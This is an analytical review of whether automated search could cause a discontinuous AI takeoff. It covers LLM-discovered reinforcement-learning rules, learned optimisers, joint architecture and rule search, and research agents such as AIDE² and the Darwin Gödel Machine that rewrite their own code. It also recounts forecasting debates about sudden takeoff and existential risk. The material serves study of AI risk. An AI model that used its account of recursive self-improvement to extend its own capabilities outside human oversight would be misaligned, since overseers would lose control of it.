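Language models can write a learning rule as code, so a search doesn't need to represent it as a neural network. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026), GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus either rewrote one component of an existing rule or combined two rules. The network, the optimiser and the rest of the training program stayed the same. To encourage new ideas, the instructions banned several standard ones, including bootstrapping. Evaluating each candidate rule required training 25 agents, five in each of five environments, and a search of ten generations took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

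On a fitness scale from 0 to 1, the best rules from GPT-5.2 scored 0.65 to 0.69 and those from Claude scored 0.37 to 0.47. The choice of language model mattered much more than chance differences between runs. After a further search over their numerical settings, the best rules were competitive with standard algorithms such as PPO and SAC. This shows that workable rules exist outside the usual human designs, but not that they are much better.

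Reported gains are larger when the search starts from a human-designed rule. *RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to revise five parts of an existing algorithm, such as how it estimates values and how it explores. The search improved the starting algorithm on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32% to 84% for three families of algorithms. But most of these gains were due to weak starting code. When the search began from strong open-source versions of SAC on nine tasks, the median gain was 2.6%.

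On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised the weaker SAC code's score from 5,094 to 9,054, while the open-source code's score rose only from 11,002 to 11,065. On the nine tasks with both starting points, the rules evolved from the weaker code beat the unmodified open-source code on five and lost on four.

Chance also has a large effect on these results. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, Li and colleagues report an average score 141 times that of the starting algorithm. The evolved rule scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs, so one successful run accounts for almost the whole gain. A search that tested each candidate once could easily discard this rule or overrate it.

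To save computation, RLDiscover gives every candidate a short run, gives the promising ones longer runs, and trains only five finalists in full. On some tasks, testing 230 candidates this way took about 87 GPU-hours instead of an estimated 1,330. Such savings make premise 4 more plausible because a search can try more rules, but the savings depend on early results predicting later ones.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares using a language model to propose learning rules with training a neural network to act as the rule. The language model needed only tens of candidates to be tested, whereas other methods can need thousands. When the task was to improve one part of PPO, the language model's rules did worse than the neural ones on the training tasks but best on new tasks, probably because they stayed close to PPO. The language model did badly when a rule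 had many unusual inputs. In one case with 20 inputs, its best proposal was almost the same as Adam, a standard optimiser. Neural rules could use all the inputs, but they needed much more experience and tended to overfit.

Each search in this comparison ran only once, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results are still evidence against a large, general gain soon. The language model's rules generalised well largely because they were close to human rules. The neural rules that differed more from human designs needed more compute and were less reliable on new tasks.

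### Optimisers in large-scale training

Developers have had more time to try learned optimisers than DiscoRL. An optimiser that halved the computation needed to train a large language model would be worth a great deal, so they have a strong incentive to use any learned optimiser that works.

The best-known learned optimiser, VeLO, took 4,000 TPU-months to train, according to *Celo2* (2026). If one TPU here means one core, that is more than twenty times the computation used for Disco103. Later learned optimisers have needed far less. *Celo* (2025) describes one that took 24 GPU-hours to train and compares it with 15 human-designed optimisers on 17 new tasks. Its successor, Celo2, needs only a few GPU-hours of training and outperforms VeLO on large tasks, including a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Searches can also produce optimisers as formulas. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers*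 (2025) reports one that is competitive with human designs and better than Adam on image tasks.

Developers who publish how they train large models still use human-designed optimisers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AdamW, a variant of Adam, as the default for nearly a decade and Muon as its first serious challenger. Muon, which people also designed, adjusts a whole matrix of weights together instead of treating each weight separately. The developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for the models' main training, and it reportedly needs about half as many steps as AdamW.

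Even this gain depends on whether the methods are compared by data or by training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, on two small language models and two image models. With equal training time, AdamW won on the language models, because the standard version of Muon spent over half the training time on its own calculations. Muon's results also worsened more than AdamW's when the settings were poorly chosen.

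A likely reason people use so few learned optimisers is the risk of using one at a scale where nobody has tested it, since a failed run of a large model wastes a great deal of computation. The computation needed to find a learned optimiser no longer explains why they are so little used. A learned optimiser would have to beat Muon in runs of large models, and Celo2's results with a model of 1.3 billion weights are still far from that.

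### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that this pattern would continue. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he accepts that searches will tune the settings of learning algorithms, but doubts that a search will do most of the design work and produce a general AI whose way of learning nobody understands.

His main reason is that automated design suits algorithms that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers. A classifier has to capture countless details about how trucks and cats look, and a computer can test it thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, is simple enough for people to write down but may take weeks to test on a supercomputer. It works by a few simple principles, such as following the gradient or expecting what has happened before to happen again.

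This slow testing limits how much information an outer loop can gain. Suppose each training run takes a month, and a developer runs 1,024 candidates at once and keeps the best. Choosing one out of 1,024 provides 10 bits of information, so a year of searching provides 120. Without a helpful prior, specifying a 125-character program takes 1,000 bits, or more than eight years of searching. Byrnes thinks a search with so little information can only adjust settings in an algorithm that people designed.

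He adds that a learned black box would run slowly. A network that has to learn to sort a list using matrix multiplications, for example, would be much less efficient than ordinary sorting code, perhaps by orders of magnitude. A commenter replied that developers could choose a network structure that suits the hardware, and expected the slowdown to be well below tenfold.

Another commenter objected that Byrnes had ignored existing research. The commenter's examples included AutoML-Zero, which builds learning algorithms from basic mathematics, and a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that arrived at temporal-difference learning, the standard form of bootstrapping.

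Byrnes replied to the second example that the search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had chosen only a loss function, the formula that an agent tries to minimise. He calculated that this function contained at most 104 bits. Using it would take thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately made the set of possible formulas broad enough to include existing algorithms, so he was not surprised that the search found one.

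AutoML-Zero is a better counterexample, because its search started from empty programs. But it also confirms that speed is the main constraint. Even for a trivial task, a good algorithm can be as rare as one in 10^12, or about 40 bits. The search was feasible because its test tasks were tiny. At its top speed of 10,000 candidates per second per processor core, 1,000 cores can test about 4 × 10^12 candidates in five days. Testing that many would be infeasible if each test took a month.

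Some commenters thought that slow progress in meta-learning should change forecasts only a little. One suggested raising the estimate of the computation needed for a fully automated approach from 10^28 operations to roughly 10^33. That is 100,000 times as much, which would delay success by many years but not rule it out.

### How far DiscoRL answers him

In 2021, Byrnes wrote that no learning algorithm designed from scratch by a search had led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since produced such results with a rule that is largely a black box. Its developers had to run experiments to find out what the rule's predictions mean, which is close to the situation Byrnes considered unlikely.

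DiscoRL also weakens the argument about bits. The estimate of 10 bits a month assumes that the outer loop gets only a score from each run and uses it only to choose a winner. DiscoRL's outer loop uses meta-gradients, which are noisy but contain far more information than a score. Each meta-gradient shows which way to change every weight in the meta-network, and the search can calculate it after a short window of training instead of waiting for the run to end.

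The answer is incomplete in two ways. First, people supplied much of DiscoRL's structure, so Byrnes could reasonably describe it as a very large set of adjustable numbers inside a human-designed framework. Second, the agents learned games that give useful feedback quickly. If a general AI needs months of experience before anyone can tell whether its learning rule is good, a short window will miss most of what matters. A rule learned from short tasks might still work on long ones, as Disco103 did on some unfamiliar games, but no experiment has tested this on tasks close to that length.

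Another difficulty for Byrnes's argument is that people who design learning algorithms also have to wait for slow training runs, and they get no more bits of information from those runs than a machine does. They succeed because they already know a lot of mathematics and remember what worked before. A language model has a similar advantage, so it may need only a few bits from each experiment. Byrnes contrasted blind search with "the usual engineering approach" of forming and testing ideas, so his objection has much less force against machines that follow that approach themselves.

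### Searching for an architecture and a rule together

So far, the searches have mostly changed either the architecture or the learning rule. The takeoff argument is stronger if a search can change both, because the best combination may be one that no separate search would find. Suppose these are the scores of two architectures with two learning rules:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Old architecture** | 70 | 66 |
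| **New architecture** | 64 | 82 |

The new architecture lowers the score from 70 to 64 under the old learning rule, and the new rule lowers it to 66 with the old architecture, so a search that changes only one of them rejects the change. Alternating between the two searches doesn't help either. Only a search that changes both at once finds the combination that scores 82. To outsiders, the improvement would look sudden, because neither change had seemed promising on its own.

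Searching for an architecture and a learning rule together is harder because every architecture can be paired with every rule. With 1,000 of each, two separate searches have 2,000 candidates to test, while a joint search has a million. Specifying a pair takes only about 20 bits, 10 for each half, but a blind search still has to test the pairs one by one. A joint search therefore needs either a good prior or feedback that shows which half to change.

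Parts of a learning algorithm do interact in this way. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that reusing data more often can help PPO but harm a simpler algorithm. RLDiscover therefore first improves each of its five parts separately, keeps the improvements that still work when combined, and only then lets the language model change several parts at once. This makes the search manageable, but it could miss a pair like the one in the table, because the first stage favours changes that help by themselves. RLDiscover does not search for the structure of the network.

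AutoML-Zero is the clearest example of a search for both learning rules and architectures. Its programs have three parts, which set up the memory, make predictions and learn from the answers. The search can change any of them, using 65 operations that are mostly familiar from secondary-school mathematics. The operations don't include ready-made layers, gradients or other ideas from machine learning. The programs begin empty, and evolution adds, removes and changes instructions at random.

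The search rediscovered small neural networks that learn by gradient descent. When Real and colleagues ran it on simple tasks that involved telling one class of CIFAR-10 photographs from another, the evolved programs outperformed a small network trained by gradient descent. These programs used several techniques that people had also discovered, including averaging the weights over time. The search also adapted the algorithm to the task. When training data was scarce, it found something similar to dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting.

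This is impressive for a search that starts with nothing, and it shows that machines can discover a structure and a learning rule together. But it is almost no evidence that joint search leads to far better learners, because the test tasks were very small and the main techniques the search found were already known.

A later system, BioNAS, adds a choice of learning rules to ordinary architecture search (Hamzaoui and Baghdadi 2025, *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules*). The rules are alternatives to backpropagation, the usual method for calculating gradients, and are closer to how brains might learn. For each connection, the search chooses one of eight operations and one of four rules, which gives 32 pairs instead of eight. For a network with ten such connections, that multiplies the number of possible designs by about a million. The search works like DARTS,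 so it doesn't have to test each combination.

The best BioNAS network reached 60.5% accuracy on ImageNet, more than twice the accuracy of two earlier brain-inspired methods, while DARTS with ordinary backpropagation reached 73.3%. On CIFAR-10, BioNAS had an error of 4.8%, compared with about 3% for DARTS. BioNAS withstood some deliberately misleading images much better than the conventional networks it was compared with, so its rules may be useful for reasons other than accuracy.

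In one experiment, Hamzaoui and Baghdadi directly tested whether the pairing matters by assigning the learning rules to the layers at random and retraining the network. The version from the search was 94.86% accurate on CIFAR-10. Three of the random versions scored between 94.83% and 94.88%, and a fourth scored 92.78%. So in most cases, choosing the right rule for each layer made almost no difference. The four rules are closely related, though, and less similar rules might interact more strongly.

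Research agents that edit an entire training program can also change the architecture and the learning rule together, so in principle they could find a pair like the one in the table. To confirm that they had found one, researchers would need to test the new architecture with the old rule and the new rule with the old architecture, and find that both do worse than the original pair.

There is very little evidence for joint search of architectures and learning rules. AutoML-Zero rediscovered known ideas on tiny tasks, and BioNAS performed worse than conventional methods. Neither has found an architecture and a learning rule that fail separately but together beat the best human design. A forecaster can reasonably treat such a discovery as possible, but would have to estimate its probability almost entirely from theory.

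## Whether one search could jump past all earlier systems

A single search could cause a discontinuity only if it went from ordinary systems to an extraordinary one before anyone built something in between. In January 2020, Rohin Shah and a LessWrong commenter called Ofer debated whether this could happen. They were discussing issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, in which Shah summarised interviews with four researchers, including himself, who were fairly optimistic about AI safety and thought discontinuities unlikely.

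Shah's optimism depended heavily on people seeing problems in weaker systems first. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing extra, but at 70% if takeoff was discontinuous. He was much less sure of the 70% figure.

### The billion-dollar search

Shah asked how anyone could stumble on the principles of intelligence by trial and error. Ofer answered with a thought experiment in which a leading AI company spends $1 billion on a single architecture search, in a search space slightly different from earlier ones. The search comes across a complicated architecture that becomes a general AI after a massive training run.

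Shah replied that a sudden takeoff seems to require a fragile design, meaning one that stops working after even a slight change. If imperfect versions also worked, people would probably have found one earlier. But architecture searches usually improve their candidates through small changes, and such a local search can't gradually approach a fragile design. A combination lock is fragile in this sense, because a guess with one wrong digit opens it no further than a random guess.

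Ofer didn't think the scenario needed fragility. Capability could rise gradually during the search, which might test many near misses before it found general AI, but the result would still be sudden if no system before this search had come close. Ofer found this especially plausible if nobody had run a search of similar size, or if the search took a very different path from earlier ones. A new random starting point or a slightly different search space might be enough to change the path.

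Shah then applied his objection to the researchers. If they work by trial and error, their field is also a local search through ideas, and someone still has to stumble on the right search to run. They would also try a $10 million search before a $1 billion one, unless they had a compelling reason to think only the larger one would work. Spending more on architecture search had so far brought relatively small improvements, and Shah asked why spending another 1,000 or 10,000 times more would be different.

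Ofer accepted that there would be a $10 million search, and perhaps a $100 million one, but wouldn't predict whether the last of these would come close to general AI. He thought the billion-dollar search might succeed by luck. He also distrusted extrapolating the trend, because doing so with data from before 2011 would probably have missed the deep-learning revolution. Shah thought the extrapolation would have worked reasonably well if it had used computation instead of calendar years, since the amount of computation people used changed around 2012. To Shah, Ofer had shown only that the scenario was possible, not that it was likely.

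Ofer also restated Shah's position as a prediction that, just before a lab creates the first general AI, its researchers are very unlikely to believe they have almost no chance of doing so within 30 days. Shah accepted this as close enough to his view.

### What ten times the money buys

Shah then compared a $100 million search with a $1 billion one. Ten times the money pays for up to ten times as many candidates, or candidates up to ten times as large.

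If the search picks candidates at random, testing ten times as many makes success at most ten times as likely, and the quality of the best candidate may improve by much less. For example, if each candidate's quality is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected best of *n* candidates is *n*/(*n* + 1). Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises that from 0.990 to 0.999, a gain of less than 0.01.

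This calculation assumes that quality has a ceiling and that many candidates are close to it. Shah acknowledged that a larger share of real designs is probably poor, but expected guided search to compensate. If quality has no ceiling and the share of designs that score above *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the typical best score grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so ten times as many candidates raise it about 3.2-fold.

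Ofer objected that a design can be robust and still very rare. If only one in 10^10 of the designs a search can reach is a general AI, a search with ten times the budget is roughly ten times as likely to find one. Shah answered that near misses would be more common, perhaps one in 10^9, so a search would probably find one of those first.

With these numbers, a jump is still fairly likely. If the $100 million search tests 10^9 random designs and the $1 billion search tests 10^10, the larger search has a 63% chance of finding a general AI. The smaller search has a 33% chance of finding neither a general AI nor a near miss, so about a third of the larger search's successes would be a surprise. If near misses are one in 10^8 designs instead, that share falls to about one in 24,000. So Shah's argument is strong only if near misses are much more than ten times as common as successes.

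He had a reason to think they are. Suppose a design has a thousand settings with ten options each, and only one of the 10^1,000 combinations is the best. Then 9,000 combinations differ from it in one setting, and about 40 million differ in two. If two wrong settings do little harm, near misses outnumber the best design by tens of millions to one. If any wrong setting ruins the design, there are no near misses, but then a local search has almost no chance of finding the best design.

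Shah saw no reason why making the candidates ten times larger would turn something not even close to general AI into general AI. Such a jump would also have been inconsistent with experience in machine learning up to then.

### Searches that get stuck

These calculations treat candidates as independent, but Ofer had in mind searches that build on earlier candidates. Such a search can get stuck at a near miss that no small change improves. A smaller search might stop there, while a larger one might find several near misses and then a general AI.

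Shah agreed that the $100 million search could fail by getting stuck at a near miss, but said that it would then already have found something close to general AI. So although getting stuck would explain why the smaller search failed, it wouldn't explain why nobody had seen anything close.

A jump requires the smaller search to get stuck at a much lower level of quality than the larger one reaches. Suppose one starting point in 1,000 leads to general AI and all the others lead to mediocre systems. A search with 30 starting points has a 3% chance of success, and one with 300 has a 26% chance. When the larger search succeeds, the smaller one will almost always have found nothing close, even though quality rises gradually along the successful path.

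Whether a jump is likely therefore depends on where the near misses are. If they are spread throughout the search space, a search with a tenth of the budget will probably find one, but a jump is quite possible if they are all close to the successes, in a region that earlier searches never entered.

Results from architecture search mostly support Shah, since random search did almost as well as guided search and separate runs usually reached similar accuracy. But people had filled those search spaces with good designs. Ofer's picture fits a broad space like AutoML-Zero's better, because good algorithms there can be as rare as one in 10^12. So far, searching such spaces has been practical only with tiny test tasks.

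### Whether removing people could cause the jump

Ofer also suggested that a search might make sudden progress because an important part of it runs without people. Shah replied that this would require two things. First, the automation must be much cheaper, faster or more effective than the people it replaces, which raises the question of why nobody automated the work earlier. Second, the jump must come as soon as the work is automated. Otherwise the automated system becomes the new baseline, and later systems look like gradual improvements on it.

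Shah thought architecture search and meta-learning definitely failed the second condition because they were already automated, and a billion-dollar search is no more automated than a million-dollar one. Ofer replied that in some cases there had never been people to replace, as when OpenAI scaled up its first GPT model to make GPT-2. But the absence of people can't explain a jump in those cases either, so the argument again depends on luck or scale.

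Even a sudden arrival of human-level AI might not lead to a fast takeoff. Shah asked why such an AI would improve AI any faster than people had. Its improvements would compound, but he considered that the standard picture of a continuous takeoff. Ofer answered that the first model to pass a strong version of the Turing test might already be superintelligent. This is an even stronger assumption, because the search would have to skip human-level AI as well as the systems below it.

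### An efficient algorithm that arrives late

A jump could also come from a computation overhang, which exists when a new algorithm needs much less computation than people already have. Suppose companies have spent years building data centres for an inefficient method. If someone then finds a method that needs a hundredth of the computation, the companies can immediately do the equivalent of a training run 100 times as large.

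Steven Byrnes, who doubted in 2021 that automated search would do most of the work of designing a general AI, expects a sudden takeoff of this kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is slang for such a takeoff), Byrnes (2025) argues that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still undiscovered. His evidence is the human brain, whose cortex he describes as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. He points out that the design of the whole brain has to fit into a small genome, and that humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets with that same design, unmodified.

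Byrnes guesses that one gaming GPU could train a human-level system from scratch. This would take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. He expects at most about two years between the new method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence, and he doesn't rule out a single training run that goes from one to the other. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, which would only shorten the last part.

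Byrnes accepts that weaker versions would come first, but thinks hardly anyone would notice them. Language models became useful early by imitating human text. The new kind of AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. It would attract little attention until it could do something that language models can't, which would take longer as language models improve. By then, its developers would have solved most of the problems.

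One objection is that someone would already have found such a profitable algorithm. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but mentions wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as inventions that could have come much earlier. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote despite a $1 million prize, and argues that a proof can be hard to find without being complicated. He expects language models to help discover the new algorithm only as ordinary research tools. If they instead discover it mostly by themselves, very capable AI will exist before the jump, so the jump will be smaller.

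Byrnes has since changed how he describes the limits of language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he says that "plateau" was never the right word, because the models can keep improving in some ways while remaining weaker than people in others. He also says their progress would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess. He still expects a different kind of AI to overtake them.

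### Why weaker versions might come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to use early, inefficient versions of any new method, perhaps combined with language models, and to run them on the largest available computers. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research with a much bigger system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

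This is similar to Shah's argument, with inefficient versions of the algorithm as the near misses. An overhang allows a new algorithm to run at enormous scale immediately, but it also makes a poor version useful sooner. The overhang causes a jump only if the first version that works at all is already very efficient.

Greenblatt doubts that a simple algorithm would be quick to perfect. The core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to develop. Byrnes asked what could hold a new method back once it was clearly impressive. Greenblatt answers that the method might be inefficient at first, needing 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain, and that closing that gap would take time. He expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

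They also disagree about AlphaZero. Byrnes says that matching a skilled human took a lot of work and becoming strongly superhuman took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman needed 30 to 300 times as much computation. He measures the distance in standard deviations of human skill, placing a skilled player 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it. Go programs gained about 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, but he expects AI in general to gain only about 1.2 when it matches the best people. At that rate, covering the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation. If Greenblatt is right about the rate, Byrnes's algorithm would have to be extraordinarily efficient to pass through the human range in one run.

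Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm is unlikely to be fragile, because evolution is a local search and so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. A replier pointed out that people who copy the brain may not add the parts in the order in which they evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. One innovation may also account for most of the value. The evolutionary argument therefore shows that a gradual path exists, but it doesn't show that researchers will take it.

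The evidence from existing architectures is ambiguous too. According to a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, several alternatives, including xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without greatly exceeding it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. According to a reply, the bottleneck could come from their shared general approach. Byrnes would also expect this pattern, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

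It is easier to check that the computation is affordable. In 2025, a commenter estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 operations, very roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. At those prices, many small groups could test brain-like algorithms. This makes a discovery by an obscure group more plausible, but more people could also find a weaker version first.

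Byrnes expects deliberate research to produce the new algorithm, as it has produced the main learning algorithms behind large AI systems so far, so his argument does not support automated search in particular. If he is right about the overhang, a search could in principle make the same discovery, but he has not shown that it would.

### Thresholds and steep growth

In another LessWrong discussion, Lukas Gloor suggested that learning how to learn might have a threshold. He imagined many copies of his 12-year-old self spending 1,000 subjective years studying the internet, and thought they would probably produce nothing of value. Copies of his 19-year-old self might, because they might be able to plan flexibly, divide the work sensibly and change their approach as they learned. He wasn't sure the transition between the two would be gradual.

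He also argued that small differences in learning ability grow over time. A pupil who scores 100% on a school test may be only slightly ahead of one who scores 95%, but the better learner also chooses better books and understands more of each. By the end of university, the gap may be enormous. If AI systems differ in the same way, one slightly above the threshold might learn far more from the internet than one slightly below it. Gloor called parts of this highly speculative.

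Self-training in language models is a more concrete case where a threshold might exist. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes predicts that a model that keeps training on its own conclusions would eventually learn its own mistakes and make more mistakes because of them. A small gain in the model's ability to detect mistakes could be enough for it to keep improving instead. But developers can also check a model's conclusions with experiments or human reviewers, which should let weaker models benefit from some self-training and make the transition less abrupt.

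Whether there is a jump can also depend on how progress is measured. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the researchers in the newsletter, expects intelligence to consist of many separate tools that people will have to find one by one. Shah thinks a few underlying abilities, such as learning from culture, matter for almost every task. When AI reaches roughly human level in those abilities, the number of tasks on which it beats people could rise suddenly. He doesn't think this number is a good measure of progress, because it would barely change until AI was close to human level.

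Gloor also argues that steep but continuous growth can look like a jump because companies release new systems only occasionally. Suppose the best system's ability, on some suitable scale, grows tenfold each month. Two systems released two months apart would then differ 100-fold, even though growth was continuous. A company two months ahead of its rivals might gain a decisive advantage.

Ofer's billion-dollar search is similar if capability rises gradually while it runs, because outsiders see only the result. People inside the company could follow the search day to day, so they would get some warning. But Gloor's argument does not explain why growth would be so steep.

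### How EfficientZero divided Yudkowsky and Christiano

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about EfficientZero, a real example of rapid progress. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced the system, which learns Atari games from very little experience. The main test, Atari 100k, gives a program the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 games.

EfficientZero is based on MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will develop and plans ahead. MuZero learns its predictions only from rewards, estimated values and choices of action, which provide little information per frame. EfficientZero also compares its predicted next state with its own representation of the next frame, which gives it at least a few hundred numbers to learn from. The previous best program on the test, SPR, already made detailed predictions of this kind but didn't plan ahead as MuZero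 does.

EfficientZero's mean score was 2.7 times the previous best, and its median score was 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought these ratios were a poor measure of the size of the advance and asked how much more experience an earlier program would need to reach the same score. The writer Gwern guessed that the most data-efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as much.

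Yudkowsky said that the gain, if real, contradicted Christiano's view of progress, because it was large and came in what Yudkowsky considered the most important line of research towards general AI. Christiano thought that the sample efficiency of the best algorithms for this test had risen about fourfold one year, twofold the next, and now fourfold again with EfficientZero. Those rough figures multiply to a 32-fold gain, or five doublings, two of which came from EfficientZero. That is a large share for one paper, but it is consistent with the trend.

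Christiano suspected the true gain was more than fourfold, which would be somewhat surprising. But few people had worked on this test, and he thought combining the earlier methods would have beaten the record. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried equally hard to improve the same result and failed. He also wanted to count all the cases in which new work brought only modest gains, since a few exceptions don't refute a claim about what usually happens.

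Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to general AI might be just as neglected. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this being false. He expects investment to grow with the stakes, making any field close to transformative AI far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. A major application from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be surprised if EfficientZero proved crucial to making reinforcement learning work in robotics.

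EfficientZero is weak evidence that the billion-dollar search could jump past every earlier system, because people designed it, its main ideas already existed, and a fourfold gain is far too small for such a jump. But the dispute suggests that jumps are more likely where few people are looking. Searches for learning rules have received much less attention than the training of language models, which makes a surprise there more plausible, although large investments in companies such as Clune's Recursive Superintelligence reduce that chance.

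### The transformer as a late discovery

The transformer is a better test of what a single architecture can do. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reached a factor of 352 by 2023. But the gain arrived gradually because people discovered the transformer before they had computers large enough for an advantage that large.

If researchers had instead kept scaling up LSTMs until 2023 and only then discovered the transformer, the first full-size training run would have gained most of the 352-fold improvement at once. When an architecture's advantage grows with scale, discovering it later produces a larger jump. This is the best historical support for Byrnes's kind of overhang, though the 352-fold estimate is a long extrapolation.

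Even in this imagined history, people might have found an intermediate architecture. The LSTM's descendant xLSTM now matches the transformer, so researchers who stayed with LSTMs could have improved them step by step, and would have had a strong incentive to do so as training runs became more expensive.

Small experiments could also have given some warning. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible in the very small models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. A lab that compared a new architecture with the old one at several small sizes, rather than just one, could notice such a trend before paying for a full-size run.

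## AI research agents that improve themselves

The searches described so far produce better models or learning rules. A search can also produce a research agent. A better agent could speed up the next search, which premise 6 of the takeoff argument requires.

The controller in Zoph and Le's architecture search received only scores and chose from options that people had listed. A research agent built on a language model can read code, error messages and papers, and it can rewrite the program that defines the options. The agent is itself partly a program, so it or another agent can rewrite that part too.

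### AIDE² and its eight-day run

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which one research agent rewrites another.

In the inner loop, an agent receives a working program and a score to improve. It edits the program, runs it and looks at the result, again and again, until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It then submits one version, which the system scores on private data that the agent never sees. The tasks are training machine-learning models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. (A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a language model.)

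In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The new version does all the tasks on the same budget and replaces the old one only if its average private score is higher. Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade means more progress per dollar. The outer agent used Claude Opus 4.7, and the inner agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

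The main run went through 99 rewrites in eight days without human help, about one every two hours. Seven of them together raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

The successful changes were mostly sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and pasted its entire history into each prompt. The final agent divided its attempts among five strategies and favoured those that had worked. Every five steps, it also tried a different strategy on the best solution. It read a short summary instead of the full history, which made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left money for more attempts. Some of the new code had no effect. For example, a rule meant to avoid solutions with lucky scores never changed which solution the agent chose.

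The private scores decided which rewrites survived, so they can't show by themselves that the agent improved in general. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested several versions on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent (step 85) | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
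| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent was better than the starting agent, including on weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the run. It also clearly beat the human-built agent on the programming contests, where the human-built agent did no better than the starting agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench the two were about equal, given the margins of error. The final agent won by a large margin on weather forecasting, but that result comes from one task with three runs per agent.

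The starting agent was a simplified version of an earlier agent that people had designed, and that earlier agent served as the outer agent that proposed all the rewrites. The eight days of machine work therefore relied on human work and did not replace two years of it.

### Whether the gains sped up

The agent's improvement slowed over the run. The seven successful rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the last 14 attempts all failed. By step 47, the agent had made 70% of its total gain on ALE-Bench and nearly all of its gain on FML-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, the agent from step 47 scored slightly higher than the final one.

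The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of real improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if no rewrite were better than the original and scores differed only by luck, a system that keeps every new record would still accept 4.2 of 99 proposals on average. Most of these would come early, because each record is harder to beat than the last. Two further runs of AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites, bringing the average over all three runs to 4.3. The case for real improvement therefore depends on the benchmarks outside the run.

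Much of the system never changed, including the weights of both language models, the tasks, the budget and the rule for accepting a rewrite. The outer agent also stayed the same in the main run. When Srikanth and colleagues later let the agent from step 47 do the rewriting, it matched the final result of the human-built agent in about 20 steps instead of 40. That would be an important gain if it were real, but three runs per agent are too few to tell.

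A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On a budget of $20 per task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench using the final agent's harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 using the original harness. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness gave Fable 5 no measurable benefit. If stronger models depend less and less on the harness, some of the improvements a harness search finds will lose their value with each new model.

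### An agent that edits its own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that does the tasks also rewrites its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Jeff Clune is one of the project's senior researchers.

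The system starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. At each step, it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

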